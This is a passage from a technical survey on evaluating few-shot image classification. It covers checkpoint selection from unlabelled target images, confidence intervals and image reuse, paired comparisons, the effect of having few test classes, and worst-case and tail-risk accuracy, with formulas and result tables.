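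The procedure starts by finding $t_{valid}$, the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy. It will choose either this checkpoint or an earlier one. It then passes the five target pictures through every checkpoint, along with validation pictures from the source dataset, and summarises the activations of each hidden layer in four numbers. If $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$ in a layer with $D$ features, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures, these are, up to constant factors,

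$$m_1=\frac{1}{D}\sum_i \mathbb{E}[z_i],\qquad m_2=\frac{1}{D}\sum_i \mathbb{E}[z_i]^2$$

$$m_3=\frac{1}{D}\sum_i \mathbb{E}[z_i^2],\qquad m_4=\frac{1}{D(D-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{E}[z_iz_j]$$

The first is the average activation. The difference $m_3-m_2$ is the average variance of a feature across pictures, and $m_4$ reflects whether different features tend to be active together. Guiroy and colleagues use products of at most two activations because five pictures are too few to estimate anything more complicated.

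Each layer and each of the four numbers now has a source curve and a target curve over the course of training. For every possible stopping time $t$, the method computes the correlation $r$ between the two curves from $t$ to $t_{valid}$, and from it the divergence

$$d(t) = -\,r_{(t,\,t_{valid}]}\times(t_{valid}-t)$$

The method picks the layer, the number and the time with the largest $d$, and keeps the checkpoint from that time. For example, a correlation of −0.8 over the last 20 epochs gives $d = 16$, so it is chosen over a correlation of −0.9 over the last 10, which gives 9. If no pair of curves diverges, the largest $d$ is zero, at $t_{valid}$, and the method keeps the same checkpoint as ordinary validation.

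Guiroy and colleagues tested this on 5-way 1-shot tasks with a four-layer convolutional network, using pairs of source and target datasets from Meta-Dataset. They repeated each experiment with 50 target support sets and three training runs, and excluded from the evaluation the images used to decide when to stop training. The table gives average accuracy on the target tasks.

| Meta-learner | Validation | Activation-based stopping | Best checkpoint |
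|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 39.01% | 40.51% | 41.11% |
| Prototypical networks | 36.87% | 37.35% | 38.13% |
| Matching networks | 41.78% | 42.09% | 43.19% |

On average, the method closed 47.8% of the gap between the checkpoint chosen by validation and the best one. The method closed 69.2% of the gap where the chosen checkpoint reached less than 95% of the best accuracy, and 14.5% elsewhere. The absolute gains are small. Averaged over the three meta-learners, the gap is about 1.6 points and the method recovers about 0.8. MAML gains the most, at 1.5 points, while matching networks gain 0.3.

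Guiroy and colleagues also tried a simpler method with the same five pictures. They gave the pictures random labels, trained MAML's output layer on them and kept the checkpoint with the lowest support loss. This increased MAML's gap by 54.1% on average, whereas activation-based stopping closed 71.4% of it. The increase fits their 2019 finding that support loss can keep falling while query accuracy gets worse. Validation tasks from a third dataset sometimes worked better than ordinary validation, but the result depended heavily on which dataset they picked.

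The method assumes that someone has unlabelled target pictures and has kept the old checkpoints. Guiroy and colleagues give the example of a car that learns road signs in North America, then moves to another country and collects unlabelled pictures there. The assumption is reasonable for a system that will face many tasks from one new source, but less so for a general-purpose meta-learner, which would need a separate checkpoint for every source. The comparison with validation is also slightly uneven, because the validation baseline has no information about the target. Under the definition, the choice of checkpoint is now part of the learning algorithm, so the score depends on five more pictures. The effect is small here, with a standard deviation of 0.13 to 0.38 points across support sets.

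A more serious weakness is that the method picks the strongest divergence among 16 pairs of curves, one for each combination of four layers and four numbers. With only five target pictures, some pairs may diverge by chance, and this risk should grow with the number of layers.

### Neural Coherence

Guiroy, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Coherence*, turned activation-based stopping into a more general method and adapted it to large networks. As before, it compares the directions in which source and target activations move. But it now looks for a point that separates a period of agreement from a period of disagreement, rather than for disagreement alone. If $r_{a,b}$ is the correlation between the source and target curves from checkpoint $a$ to checkpoint $b$, and $\tau$ is the last checkpoint under consideration, the chosen point is

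$$i^*=\arg\max_i\left[\frac{i}{\tau}\,r_{0,i}-\frac{\tau-i}{\tau}\,r_{i,\tau}\right]$$

In a small network, the method still relies on the one layer and summary number with the clearest separation. In a deep network, each layer $l$ proposes its own stopping time $t_l$, and the method takes a weighted average:

$$t^*=\sum_l \alpha_l t_l$$

The weight $\alpha_l$ is larger for layers with stronger divergence, and the weights add up to 1. One accidental divergence therefore has much less influence. (An average can also land badly, though. If half the layers point to epoch 50 and half to epoch 250, it gives epoch 150, which no layer proposed.)

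The paper's main few-shot results repeat the 2022 figures exactly, so they aren't new evidence. But it adds results for a deeper network, ResNet-18, trained on miniImageNet and tested on Omniglot. Choosing checkpoints with Neural Coherence instead of ordinary validation raised accuracy from 52.4% to 55.4% for MAML, from 61.4% to 62.5% for prototypical networks and from 57.3% to 62.9% for matching networks. The best checkpoints would have given 55.9%, 66.9% and 64.9%.

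The larger experiments used ConvNeXt-L, an image network with around 200 million parameters and over 200 hidden layers. Guiroy and colleagues pretrained it on ImageNet, used five unlabelled target images to choose a checkpoint, and trained a new linear classifier on its frozen features. The scores below still test whether the method picks good checkpoints, but they are not average query accuracies, because this is ordinary transfer learning rather than few-shot adaptation.

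| Target dataset | Source validation | Activation-based stopping | Neural Coherence | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 41.72% | 40.17% | 43.80% | 44.45% |
| iNaturalist | 19.46% | 17.23% | 21.13% | 21.40% |
| PlantNet-300K | 35.08% | 27.78% | 35.08% | 35.08% |
| EuroSAT | 74.87% | 63.47% | 74.53% | 74.87% |

Neural Coherence closed 76% of the gap on Food-101 and, according to these figures, 86% on iNaturalist, although the paper's text gives 82% for the latter. On the other two datasets, validation had already found the best checkpoint, and Neural Coherence did as well or nearly as well. These two matter because a method that always stopped early would look good on the first two but fail on them. The 2022 method does fail on them, and it scores below plain validation on all four datasets.

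On four target datasets, checkpoints chosen with Neural Coherence from one unlabelled picture did better than checkpoints chosen by accuracy on 20 labelled pictures. Accuracy on 20 pictures can only change in steps of five percentage points, which is too coarse to separate checkpoints that differ by one or two.

For checkpoint selection, the method assumes that the best checkpoint for the target comes no later than the best one for the source. Guiroy and colleagues base this assumption on their experiments, and there is no general reason it must hold. If accuracy on the target kept improving after source validation had peaked, the method could not select the later checkpoints.

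They also used the idea to choose training data. In one case, the target was miniImageNet and the candidates were Omniglot and a dataset of textures. They trained models on different mixtures of the two and checked whether the target activations moved with the texture activations as the share of textures grew, and did the same for Omniglot. Coherence was 96% towards textures and 56% towards Omniglot, and training on textures did give better accuracy on miniImageNet. Across five target datasets, this method worked better than picking the training set with the highest validation accuracy. Validation accuracy is a poor guide here because it depends on how easy the training dataset is. Almost any meta-learner scores well on Omniglot, so a high score there is little evidence of how it will do on photographs.

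## Estimating the average from a finite dataset

Even with the target tasks and the checkpoint settled, a tester can't compute the average exactly. There are only so many labelled images, and time to score only so many episodes. Nearly every few-shot paper estimates the average in the same way:

1. Draw an episode at random from the test classes, with K support pictures and Q query pictures for each of its N classes.
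2. Adapt the model to the support set and record $A_t$, the fraction of the NQ queries that it labels correctly.
3. Put all the pictures back and repeat until there are M episodes.
4. Report the mean accuracy with a 95% confidence interval.

The interval comes from the spread of the episode accuracies:

$$\bar A=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}A_t,\qquad s^2=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{t=1}^{M}(A_t-\bar A)^2,\qquad \bar A\pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt M}$$

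The ratio $s/\sqrt M$ is the standard error of the mean. The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which is a good approximation to the distribution of the mean accuracy over several hundred independent episodes.

### Spread between episodes and noise from the queries

Let $a_t$ be the true accuracy of the adapted classifier in episode $t$, meaning the accuracy it would have on an unlimited number of queries. The measured accuracy $A_t$ varies because $a_t$ differs between episodes and because a finite query set measures $a_t$ imprecisely. If the queries are independent draws, the two parts add up:

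$$\mathrm{Var}(A_t)=\mathrm{Var}(a_t)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t(1-a_t)]}{NQ}$$

Suppose the mean accuracy is 60%, the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the tester runs 600 5-way episodes with 75 queries each. The variance of the true accuracies is $0.1^2=0.0100$. Measuring each accuracy on only 75 queries adds $(0.6-0.6^2-0.1^2)/75=0.0031$. The total variance is 0.0131, so the measured accuracies have a standard deviation of 11.4 points. Dividing by $\sqrt{600}$ and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval with a half-width of about 0.9 points.

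Unlimited queries would reduce the half-width only to 0.8 points, while ten times as many episodes would reduce it to 0.3. With one query per class, it would be 1.9 points, close to the 1.84 that Finn and colleagues reported for MAML, although a larger spread between episodes could produce the same half-width.

$a_t$ varies with the support set as well as the classes. The earlier example with two bell curves at −1 and +1 has only one task, yet the 1-shot learner's true accuracy has a standard deviation of about 17 points across support sets.

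### The same images, again and again

The standard procedure puts the images back after each episode, so the episodes overlap. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how this affects the confidence interval in *Oops, I Sampled It Again*. The usual interval, which they call closed, gives the likely range of results if someone repeated the experiment with new episodes drawn from the same images. An open interval gives the likely range if someone also collected new images from the same source.

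The difference is easiest to see in a formula. Let $D$ be the collection of test images, $\mu_D$ the mean accuracy over every episode that it allows, and $\sigma_D^2$ the variance between those episodes. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar A)=\mathrm{Var}(\mu_D)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_D^2]}{M}$$

The closed interval covers only the last term, which a tester can make as small as desired by running more episodes. The first term depends on which images are in the collection, and extra episodes do not reduce it.

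Lafargue and colleagues used 5-way 5-shot episodes with 15 queries per class, so each episode contains 100 images. The test split of DTD, the texture dataset in Meta-Dataset, has 840 images. Six hundred episodes contain 60,000 images in total, so each test image appears about 71 times on average.

Lafargue and colleagues got open intervals by removing each image from the pool once an episode had used it, and drawing episodes until fewer than five classes had enough images left. The table gives their results for logistic regression fitted to the features of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions.

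| Dataset | Test images | With reuse (600 episodes) | Without reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 840 | 79.59 ± 0.52% | 84.00 ± 4.50% |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 75.79 ± 0.85% | 69.90 ± 5.59% |
| CUB (birds) | 1,770 | 96.85 ± 0.28% | 97.24 ± 1.88% |
| Omniglot | 13,180 | 90.55 ± 0.49% | 91.04 ± 0.89% |
| Fungi | 13,463 | 70.86 ± 0.88% | 74.78 ± 1.89% |
| Traffic Signs | 39,252 | 82.99 ± 0.87% | 77.02 ± 0.92% |
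| MSCOCO | 151,545 | 72.27 ± 0.78% | 67.97 ± 0.63% |
| Quickdraw | 7,710,295 | 75.79 ± 0.66% | 75.54 ± 0.36% |

Across all the datasets, networks and methods that Lafargue and colleagues tested, the intervals without reuse were on average 3.8 times as wide as those with reuse. One sentence in the paper reverses this ratio, but the results make the direction clear. On DTD the factor is almost nine. On the two largest datasets the intervals without reuse are narrower, because there are enough images for more than 600 episodes. Lafargue and colleagues accept that the usual interval may be a fair approximation there.

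DTD's 840 images allow at most eight episodes without reuse, and the published averages are consistent with seven. Seven episodes contain 525 queries, and each of the four DTD averages computed without reuse corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 525. Three of the four would be impossible with eight episodes. With so few episodes, the factor of 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval is also too small, and Lafargue and colleagues correctly replace it with the larger value from Student's t distribution.

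The ±4.50 is not the right margin for the score of 79.59%, though. The seven episodes are one of a vast number of ways to divide up the images. If every class is equally likely to appear, averaging over many such divisions can't increase the variance and normally reduces it. Reusing images therefore gives the better estimate of accuracy on new pictures of these textures, but its interval is too narrow. The right margin lies between about 0.5 and 4.5 points, and neither procedure calculates it.

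### Why the averages moved

Drawing episodes without reuse should change the width of the interval but not the quantity it estimates. On DTD, the averages with and without reuse differ by 4.4 points, just within the margin of error for the seven episodes drawn without reuse. All four reported combinations of network and method scored higher without reuse, so those seven episodes were probably easy.

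Chance can't explain the differences on the larger datasets. On Traffic Signs, all four combinations scored 6 to 9 points lower without reuse, with margins of error of about a point. Without reuse, they also scored about 4 points lower on MSCOCO, but 4 to 5 points higher on Fungi.

The likely cause is the stopping rule. Suppose a dataset has five classes with 1,000 images each and five with 100, and each episode takes 20 images from each of five classes. A small class runs out after appearing in five episodes, so all the small classes are used up after a dozen or so episodes. The remaining episodes, about 40 of some 50, all contain the same five large classes. If images were reused across episodes, only one episode in 252 would contain exactly those five, on average.

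Sampling without reuse changes the task distribution whenever classes differ in size, because it gives more weight to tasks built from large classes. The average rises if those classes are easy to tell apart and falls if they are hard to tell apart. A tester could avoid most of this effect by trimming every class to the size of the smallest one before drawing episodes, but this would leave fewer episodes.

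### Comparing two methods on the same episodes

Most readers mainly want to know whether one method beats another. Lafargue and colleagues first counted a difference between two methods as conclusive only if their separate intervals did not overlap. By this rule, DINO (a network pretrained on images without labels) beats CLIP on DTD when images are reused, at 83.29 ± 0.51% against 79.59 ± 0.52%. Without reuse, the comparison is inconclusive because the intervals overlap, at 86.10 ± 4.66% and 84.00 ± 4.50%.

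A paired test is more sensitive. It runs both methods on the same episodes and computes an interval for the mean of the differences $\Delta_t=A_t-B_t$. The variance of a difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_t)=\mathrm{Var}(A_t)+\mathrm{Var}(B_t)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A_t,B_t)$$

An episode that is hard for one method is usually hard for the other, so the covariance is positive and much of the variation cancels. Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between the episode accuracies of two methods on Traffic Signs. The table applies this correlation to the earlier example, where each method has a half-width of 0.9 points.

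| Rule for calling a difference conclusive | Smallest conclusive difference |
|---|---|
| The two separate intervals must not overlap | 1.8 points |
| The interval for the difference must exclude zero, separate episodes | 1.3 points |
| The interval for the difference must exclude zero, shared episodes | 0.7 points |

Lafargue and colleagues compared every pair among six combinations of network and method on nine datasets, for a total of 135 comparisons. Without reuse, 57 were conclusive by the overlap rule and 94 by the paired test. Some of this gain comes from the overlap rule being stricter than a 95% test needs to be, rather than from pairing (see the middle row of the table).

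Of the 114 comparisons that were conclusive under the usual procedure, with reuse, 27 became inconclusive without reuse and conclusive again with a paired test. In another 12, the paired test did not confirm the difference.

The paired tests gave little support for fine-tuning, which needs the most computation of the three methods. It was significantly better than the other methods on the same network in 4 of 36 cases and significantly worse in 14, though other hyperparameters might have changed these results.

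In one comparison, on Traffic Signs, fine-tuned DINO was significantly better than CLIP with the nearest-prototype rule when images were reused, but significantly worse in the paired test without reuse. Lafargue and colleagues conclude that a method can outperform another on a particular dataset but do worse on the distribution that dataset was drawn from.

The change in task distribution is a more likely explanation. Both results come from the same images, so if both procedures drew the same kinds of task, they would be estimating the same difference. Allowing for new images would widen the interval around that difference but would not move its centre across zero. The other Traffic Signs scores moved in the same direction. With logistic regression, for example, DINO led CLIP by 0.6 points with reuse and trailed it by 1.4 points without. Sampling without reuse favours the signs with the most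 images, and DINO probably does relatively worse on those.

Pairing requires researchers to fix the random seed and publish the accuracy on every episode. In their FewTrans benchmark, Luo and colleagues run every method on the same sequence of tasks. They also published a paired test of full fine-tuning against LoRA, which takes less compute. LoRA was 0.85 points better on average over ten datasets, with a p-value of $9\times10^{-7}$, but the difference was significant on only four of them.

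That count depends on the number of tasks, which the paper reports inconsistently. It gives 600 tasks per dataset, but its statistics are consistent with 50. In a paired test, the t statistic is $d\sqrt M$, where $M$ is the number of tasks and $d$ is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. For CIFAR-100, the paper reports $d=-0.55$ and a p-value of 0.0003. With 50 tasks, $t$ is −3.9, which matches that p-value. With 600, $t$ would be −13.5, and the p-value would be dozens of orders of magnitude smaller. The other nine datasets also fit 50 tasks. A test on 50 tasks can easily miss a difference of one point. This probably happened on the texture dataset, where LoRA led by 1.07 points with a p-value of 0.056.

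### How many queries per class

If a tester reuses images, extra queries cost only computing time. Without reuse, they also use up images that could have gone into further episodes. With $|D|$ test images in total, there are about $|D|/(N(K+Q))$ episodes. Writing $u$ for the variance of the true accuracies and $v/Q$ for the query noise, the variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar A)\approx\frac{N(K+Q)}{|D|}\Big(u+\frac{v}{Q}\Big)$$

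which is smallest at

$$Q^*=\sqrt{\frac{vK}{u}}$$

The size of the dataset does not affect $Q^*$, the best number of queries per class. In the earlier example, $u$ is 0.01 and $v$ is $0.23/5=0.046$. If those values held for any number of shots, $Q^*$ would be 2.1 with one shot, 4.8 with five and 6.8 with ten.

These values are close to the best numbers Lafargue and colleagues found on real images, which were about 1, 5 and 7. The usual 15 is too many in all three cases. With one shot, the true accuracies probably vary by more than 10 points, which would lower $Q^*$ towards 1.

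They also tested the formula on artificial data drawn from the two bell curves in the earlier example. At five shots, the variance first fell and then rose with the number of queries, as predicted. With 20 or more shots, putting all the data into one large task gave the narrowest interval. Large support sets all produce nearly the same classifier, so $u$ is close to zero and adapting again helps little.

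Choosing $Q$ well has only a modest benefit. In the 5-shot example, using 5 queries instead of 15 narrows the interval by about 14%. In Lafargue and colleagues' experiments, adjusting $Q$ raised the number of conclusive paired comparisons from 94 to 97. For a transductive method, changing $Q$ would also change the learner.

### Too few test classes

Open intervals account for new images but not new classes. Lafargue and colleagues also treat the classes in their episodes as independent draws, which can't be right for DTD, because it has seven test classes and any two 5-way episodes share at least three of them. If the question is how well a learner handles unfamiliar categories in general, the test classes are a small sample.

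In *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, Setlur and colleagues measured how the choice of test classes affects a comparison between two learners. They scored a trained prototypical network and a trained ridge-regression learner on a large pool of ImageNet classes that neither had seen, choosing checkpoints whose accuracies on the whole pool differed by a known amount, usually 0.5 points. Then they drew 100 random sets of test classes from the pool and compared the learners on each set, using 20,000 episodes per set so that noise from drawing episodes was negligible.

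| Training classes | Pool of unseen classes | Test classes per draw | True difference | Order reversed | Lead exaggerated by over 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (miniImageNet) | 120 | 20 | 0.5 points | 15% | 25% |
| 64 (miniImageNet) | 552 | 20 | 0.5 points | 20% | 24% |
| 64 (miniImageNet) | 552 | 20 | 1.0 points | 10% | 12% |
| 64 (tieredImageNet) | 552 | 20 | 0.5 points | 20% | 23% |
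| 64 (tieredImageNet) | 552 | 160 | 0.5 points | 0% | 7% |
| 351 (tieredImageNet) | 552 | 20 | 0.5 points | 9% | 15% |
| 351 (tieredImageNet) | 552 | 160 | 0.5 points | 0% | 1% |

When two learners trained on 64 classes differed by 0.5 points, the worse one came out ahead in 15 to 20% of draws with 20 test classes, the number in miniImageNet, CIFAR-FS and FC-100. With 160 test classes, it never did. For comparison, Setlur and colleagues tested two ordinary classifiers that also differed by 0.5 points on random samples of 100 images per class, and the order reversed in only 3% of samples.

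The percentages are rough because each comes from only 100 draws. A rate of 15% has a standard error of 3.6 points, so the gap between 15% and 20% could easily be due to chance. Part of the improvement with 160 classes comes from the size of the pool, since each draw then contains 29% of the pool's classes.

If the differences are roughly normal, a reversal rate of 15 to 20% implies that a measured lead of 0.5 points has a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 0.6 points across draws. A lead on 20 test classes would then have to exceed about one point for us to expect it to hold for other classes. Setlur and colleagues cite several published improvements smaller than that.

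Both learners already had the same classes in every draw, so pairing can't remove this error. It remains because some classes suit one learner better than the other, and running more episodes doesn't reduce it.

The score of a single learner is even less certain than the difference between two learners. Across sets of 20 classes drawn from the pool of 120, a prototypical network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, or a margin of about ±5. The interval reported with a prototypical network's 76.22% on miniImageNet was ±0.14. Both figures are correct, but only the larger one reflects how much accuracy could vary on new classes.

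### Averages over several datasets

Researchers who combine datasets have to combine the errors as well. Luo and colleagues print a margin of about one point next to each method's average over the ten FewTrans datasets. These margins match the plain mean of the ten separate half-widths, which is too large, because independent errors partly cancel in an average. If $h_d$ is the half-width for dataset $d$, the half-width for the average is

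$$\frac{1}{10}\sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{10}h_d^2}$$

For full fine-tuning of CLIP's image network, this gives 81.0 ± 0.3% instead of the printed 81.0 ± 1.0%. For TSA, which trains small adapters for each task, it gives 82.3 ± 0.3%. Luo and colleagues concluded from the overlapping printed margins that all the methods except linear probing perform very similarly. With the correct margins, the two intervals do not overlap, so TSA's lead of 1.3 points on these ten datasets is not just noise from drawing tasks, but it might not hold on ten others.

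In RepShiftBench, Liu and colleagues test every method on the same 1,000 episodes for each encoder–dataset pair. They cluster the paired significance tests by dataset, since results on the same dataset tend to be correlated. In one setting, their method RepICL-I beat logistic regression by 0.30 points over 45,000 episodes, but the episodes came from only nine datasets, and the lead was not significant.

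### A single task, and what to report

Papers on large pretrained networks have often not averaged accuracy over many tasks. According to Luo and colleagues, several evaluated few-shot transfer on one task, or on about three, without error bars. To show how unreliable a single-task result can be, they fine-tuned DINOv2-small on single 1-shot tasks from EuroSAT. The 95% range for accuracy on one task ran from under 50% to over 80%.

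A range that wide implies a standard deviation of nearly 8 points. An average over three tasks would have a margin of almost 9 points, compared with 0.6 for 600 tasks. If a researcher tested two methods on separate sets of three tasks, a method that is truly 2 points worse would come out ahead more than a third of the time.

A paper should state the number of test classes, test images and episodes, and whether episodes reuse images. It should give the standard deviation between episodes as well as the margin of error on the mean, because the standard deviation shows how much accuracy could vary for someone with a single task to solve. Comparisons should run every method on the same episodes and publish the accuracy on each one, so that later methods can be compared in the same way. On a benchmark with 20 test classes, a lead of less than one percentage point should count as a tie until someone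 reproduces it on other classes.

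## What the average hides about single tasks

A typical user has only one task, for which they label a few pictures, adapt the model once and have to work with the resulting classifier. Its accuracy can be far from the average over thousands of tasks, even when that average is precise. Fu, Cao and Wu (2022), in *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition*, ran one method on 500 5-way 1-shot episodes from miniImageNet. Its mean accuracy was 68.96% (95% confidence interval 68.07% to 69.85%), but accuracy on individual episodes ranged from 37.33% to close to 100%.

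The interval implies that accuracy has a standard deviation of about 10 points between episodes, or nearly 9 after removing the noise from sampling queries, assuming the usual 75 queries per episode. If the true accuracies are roughly normally distributed, about one user in seven would get a classifier with less than 60% accuracy.

### Hard tasks and unlucky support sets

A user can end up below the average because the task is hard or because the support set is a poor one. If $a(\mathcal{T},S)$ is the true accuracy on task $\mathcal{T}$ after adapting to support set $S$, its variance has two parts:

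$$\mathrm{Var}(a)=\mathrm{Var}_{\mathcal{T}}\big(\mathbb{E}_S[a\mid\mathcal{T}]\big)+\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_S(a\mid\mathcal{T})\big]$$

Query accuracy varies between tasks, after averaging over each task's support sets, and also between support sets for the same task. The usual evaluation mixes these two kinds of variation because it draws new classes and new support pictures for every episode. To separate them, a tester has to draw several support sets for each task. The distinction matters to users because someone with an unlucky support set can try other pictures, while someone with a hard task needs more examples or a better model.

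Accuracy on a task can depend heavily on which classes it contains. *Expert Training* (2020) tested Meta-SGD, a relative of MAML that also learns its step sizes, on 5-way 5-shot tasks. Meta-SGD's accuracy averaged 67.46% on random tasks, 81.92% on tasks whose classes made them semantically easy, and 58.59% on semantically hard ones.

The choice of support images can change the score on a single task, even with a large pretrained network. Luo and colleagues attribute the wide range of DINOv2-small's scores on single EuroSAT tasks to the random choice of support images, and note that changing just one can shift the result substantially.

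### The best and worst support sets

Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, searched for the support sets that give the lowest and highest query accuracy on each task. They set aside 200 pictures per class as queries and chose support pictures from another 400 per class. To find the worst set, they started with random support pictures, tried every candidate in one position, kept whichever gave the lowest query accuracy, and moved on to the next position. They made three passes over all the classes. To find the best set, they used the same method but kept the candidate that gave the highest accuracy.

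One CIFAR-FS task had the classes snail, red pepper, bed, plain and telephone. Accuracy was 73.5% with one snail picture and 53.8% with another. Changing the red pepper picture as well lowered it to 37%, and by the end of the first pass through the classes it was 2.9%.

The table gives averages over miniImageNet tasks for two of the six meta-learners they tested.

| Meta-learner | Shots | Worst support set | Random support set | Best support set |
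|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 1 | 4.69% | 53.42% | 76.46% |
| Prototypical networks | 5 | 9.53% | 70.60% | 85.33% |
| Prototypical networks | 10 | 15.39% | 75.91% | 87.31% |
| SVM | 1 | 4.82% | 59.03% | 80.38% |
| SVM | 5 | 9.52% | 75.54% | 85.41% |
| SVM | 10 | 15.93% | 80.16% | 90.63% |

The worst scores are below the 20% expected from guessing, so these classifiers are systematically wrong, much like the two-class learner in the earlier example when its support points are in reverse order.

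The pictures were unaltered and, in the cases Agarwal and colleagues inspected, correctly labelled. Most looked like ordinary examples of their class. The network's features didn't cause the low accuracy either. On a test task where the worst support set gave 2.9%, a linear classifier trained on all 400 candidates per class reached 94.3%.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the problem to how far apart the classes are relative to the spread within each class. Their theorem for two normally distributed classes requires a separation that grows in proportion to the number of embedding dimensions, which was 2,560 in their networks. The proof uses a distance where it should use a squared distance, so this requirement is far stricter than their argument needs. Correcting the error makes the required separation grow only with the square root of the number of dimensions, which is about 51 for their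 networks.

They describe bad support sets as "not prevalent" but don't estimate how common they are. On one task, 3,335 of the 3,991 support sets tested in the search gave less than 50% accuracy. That proportion is a poor estimate of how common bad sets are overall, because the search deliberately stays close to them. With 400 candidates per class, a 5-way 1-shot task has about ten trillion possible support sets.

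### Measuring difficulty

Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019), in *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, proposed a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the learner under test. They pass the episode through a fixed, conventionally trained network and compare each query with the average support features of each class. The comparison gives a probability $p(y\mid x)$ for the correct label, and the hardness of the episode is the average log-odds of a mistake over its $N_q$ queries:

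$$\Omega=\frac{1}{N_q}\sum_{(x,y)}\log\frac{1-p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

Across episodes with 5 to 160 classes, accuracy fell roughly linearly as hardness rose. Much of this trend is probably due to the number of classes. The probabilities come from cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, so the hardness of an N-way episode is always within 2 of $\log(N-1)$. That value is 1.4 for 5 classes and 5.1 for 160. Among episodes with the same number of classes and shots, accuracy also fell with hardness, and more steeply.

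*Uniform Sampling over Episode Difficulty* instead measures difficulty by the learner's own loss on the queries, then checks whether different learners find the same episodes hard. On 10,000 miniImageNet episodes, the rank correlation was above 0.65 for every pair of four training algorithms. Between a four-layer network and a deeper one, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.72, depending on the algorithm. The paper concludes that difficulty is "largely independent" of the algorithm and network, which is too strong. A rank correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation in rank unexplained, so an episode that is hard for one learner may be fairly easy for another.

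Whole datasets differ in difficulty too. In *On Measuring the Intrinsic Few-Shot Hardness of Datasets*, Zhao, Murty and Manning (2022) found that the results of many few-shot methods for pretrained language models were highly correlated across datasets.

Basu, Sharaf and colleagues (2021), in *On Hard Episodes in Meta-Learning*, found an accuracy gap of about 50 points between the easiest and hardest test episodes on CIFAR-FS, miniImageNet and tieredImageNet. They also reported that meta-learners forget hard episodes. For the 15 hardest on miniImageNet, accuracy at the end of meta-training could be about 15 points below its peak, a much larger drop than for easy episodes. However, they define hardness by the finished model's loss, which favours episodes on which the model happened to do badly at the end. Some of the drop would therefore appear even without forgetting.

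None of these measures can warn a user in advance, because calculating them requires the labels of the queries.

### A benchmark of hard tasks

Basu, Stanley and colleagues (2023), in *Hard-Meta-Dataset++*, wanted to find hard tasks in larger datasets, where the search by Agarwal and colleagues took 20 to 200 minutes per task. Their method gives every candidate picture a weight and computes each class prototype as a weighted average. It takes one gradient step on the weights to increase the query loss, applies a penalty that favours a few large weights, and keeps the pictures with the largest weights. It was at least 20 times faster than the earlier search and found tasks of similar difficulty.

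The benchmark has 2,400 tasks, 200 from each of 12 datasets. On the tasks from Meta-Dataset, leading methods were at least 20–25% less accurate than on randomly drawn tasks. The accuracy of a large vision transformer fell by about 30% with full fine-tuning but only about 20% with the nearest-prototype rule. This is good evidence that fine-tuning is more fragile, because the search used prototypes to find the tasks, which should have put the prototype rule at a disadvantage.

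CLIP's image network ranked sixth on ordinary tasks, but with fine-tuning it had the highest accuracy on the hard ones. Basu and colleagues suggest that training on images with text may make a network more robust. Another possible reason is that they chose the hard tasks to be difficult for a network pretrained with DINO, which may have lowered the accuracy of similar networks more than CLIP's.

The tasks also give clues about what makes a support set bad. In ORBIT, a dataset of phone videos recorded by blind people, the support and query pictures of hard tasks differed more in problems such as blur and poor framing. In another dataset, where the queries showed objects from the front or back, the hard support sets had many more side views. Users can reduce such mismatches by taking their example pictures in the conditions where they will use the classifier.

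### Worst case, quantile and worst fraction

Several statistics describe the low end of the distribution better than the mean does. Let $L$ be the error rate on a random task and $F(l)$ the probability that $L\le l$. The worst case is the largest value of $L$. The other two come from finance, and Lv, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization in Meta Learning*, apply them to tasks:

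$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha=\inf\{l: F(l)\ge\alpha\}$$

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\xi}\Big\{\xi+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-\xi,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

Value at risk, $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$, is a quantile. With $\alpha=0.8$, it is the lowest error rate that at least 80% of tasks do not exceed. Conditional value at risk, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$, is the mean error on the worst $1-\alpha$ of tasks, here the worst fifth. (With $\alpha=0.5$, value at risk is the median, although Lv and colleagues mistakenly say that it coincides with the mean.)

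Suppose a learner's accuracies on ten tasks are 38, 52, 61, 66, 70, 74, 77, 81, 85 and 96%. The table converts each measure back to accuracy and shows how it changes if the lowest score falls to 20%.

| Measure | Original list | Lowest score 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70.0% | 68.2% |
| Worst case | 38% | 20% |
| Quantile, $\alpha=0.8$ | 61% | 61% |
| Mean of the worst fifth | 45% | 36% |

The two highest error rates in the original list are 62% and 48%, and their mean is 55%. With $\xi=39$, the formula also gives $39+5\times(9+23)/10=55$. The quantile doesn't depend on how bad the tasks beyond it are, so it stays the same when the lowest score falls.

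The worst case depends on a single episode, so it is a noisy basis for comparing methods. Fu and colleagues point out that the method S2M2_R had a mean accuracy 3.64 points lower than LR-DC's but a worst case 0.25 points higher. If episode accuracies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the lowest of 500 varies by nearly 4 points from one set of episodes to the next, so a difference of 0.25 points is negligible. The worst case also gets lower with more episodes, averaging about 3.0 standard deviations below the mean with 500 episodes and 3.9 with 10,000.

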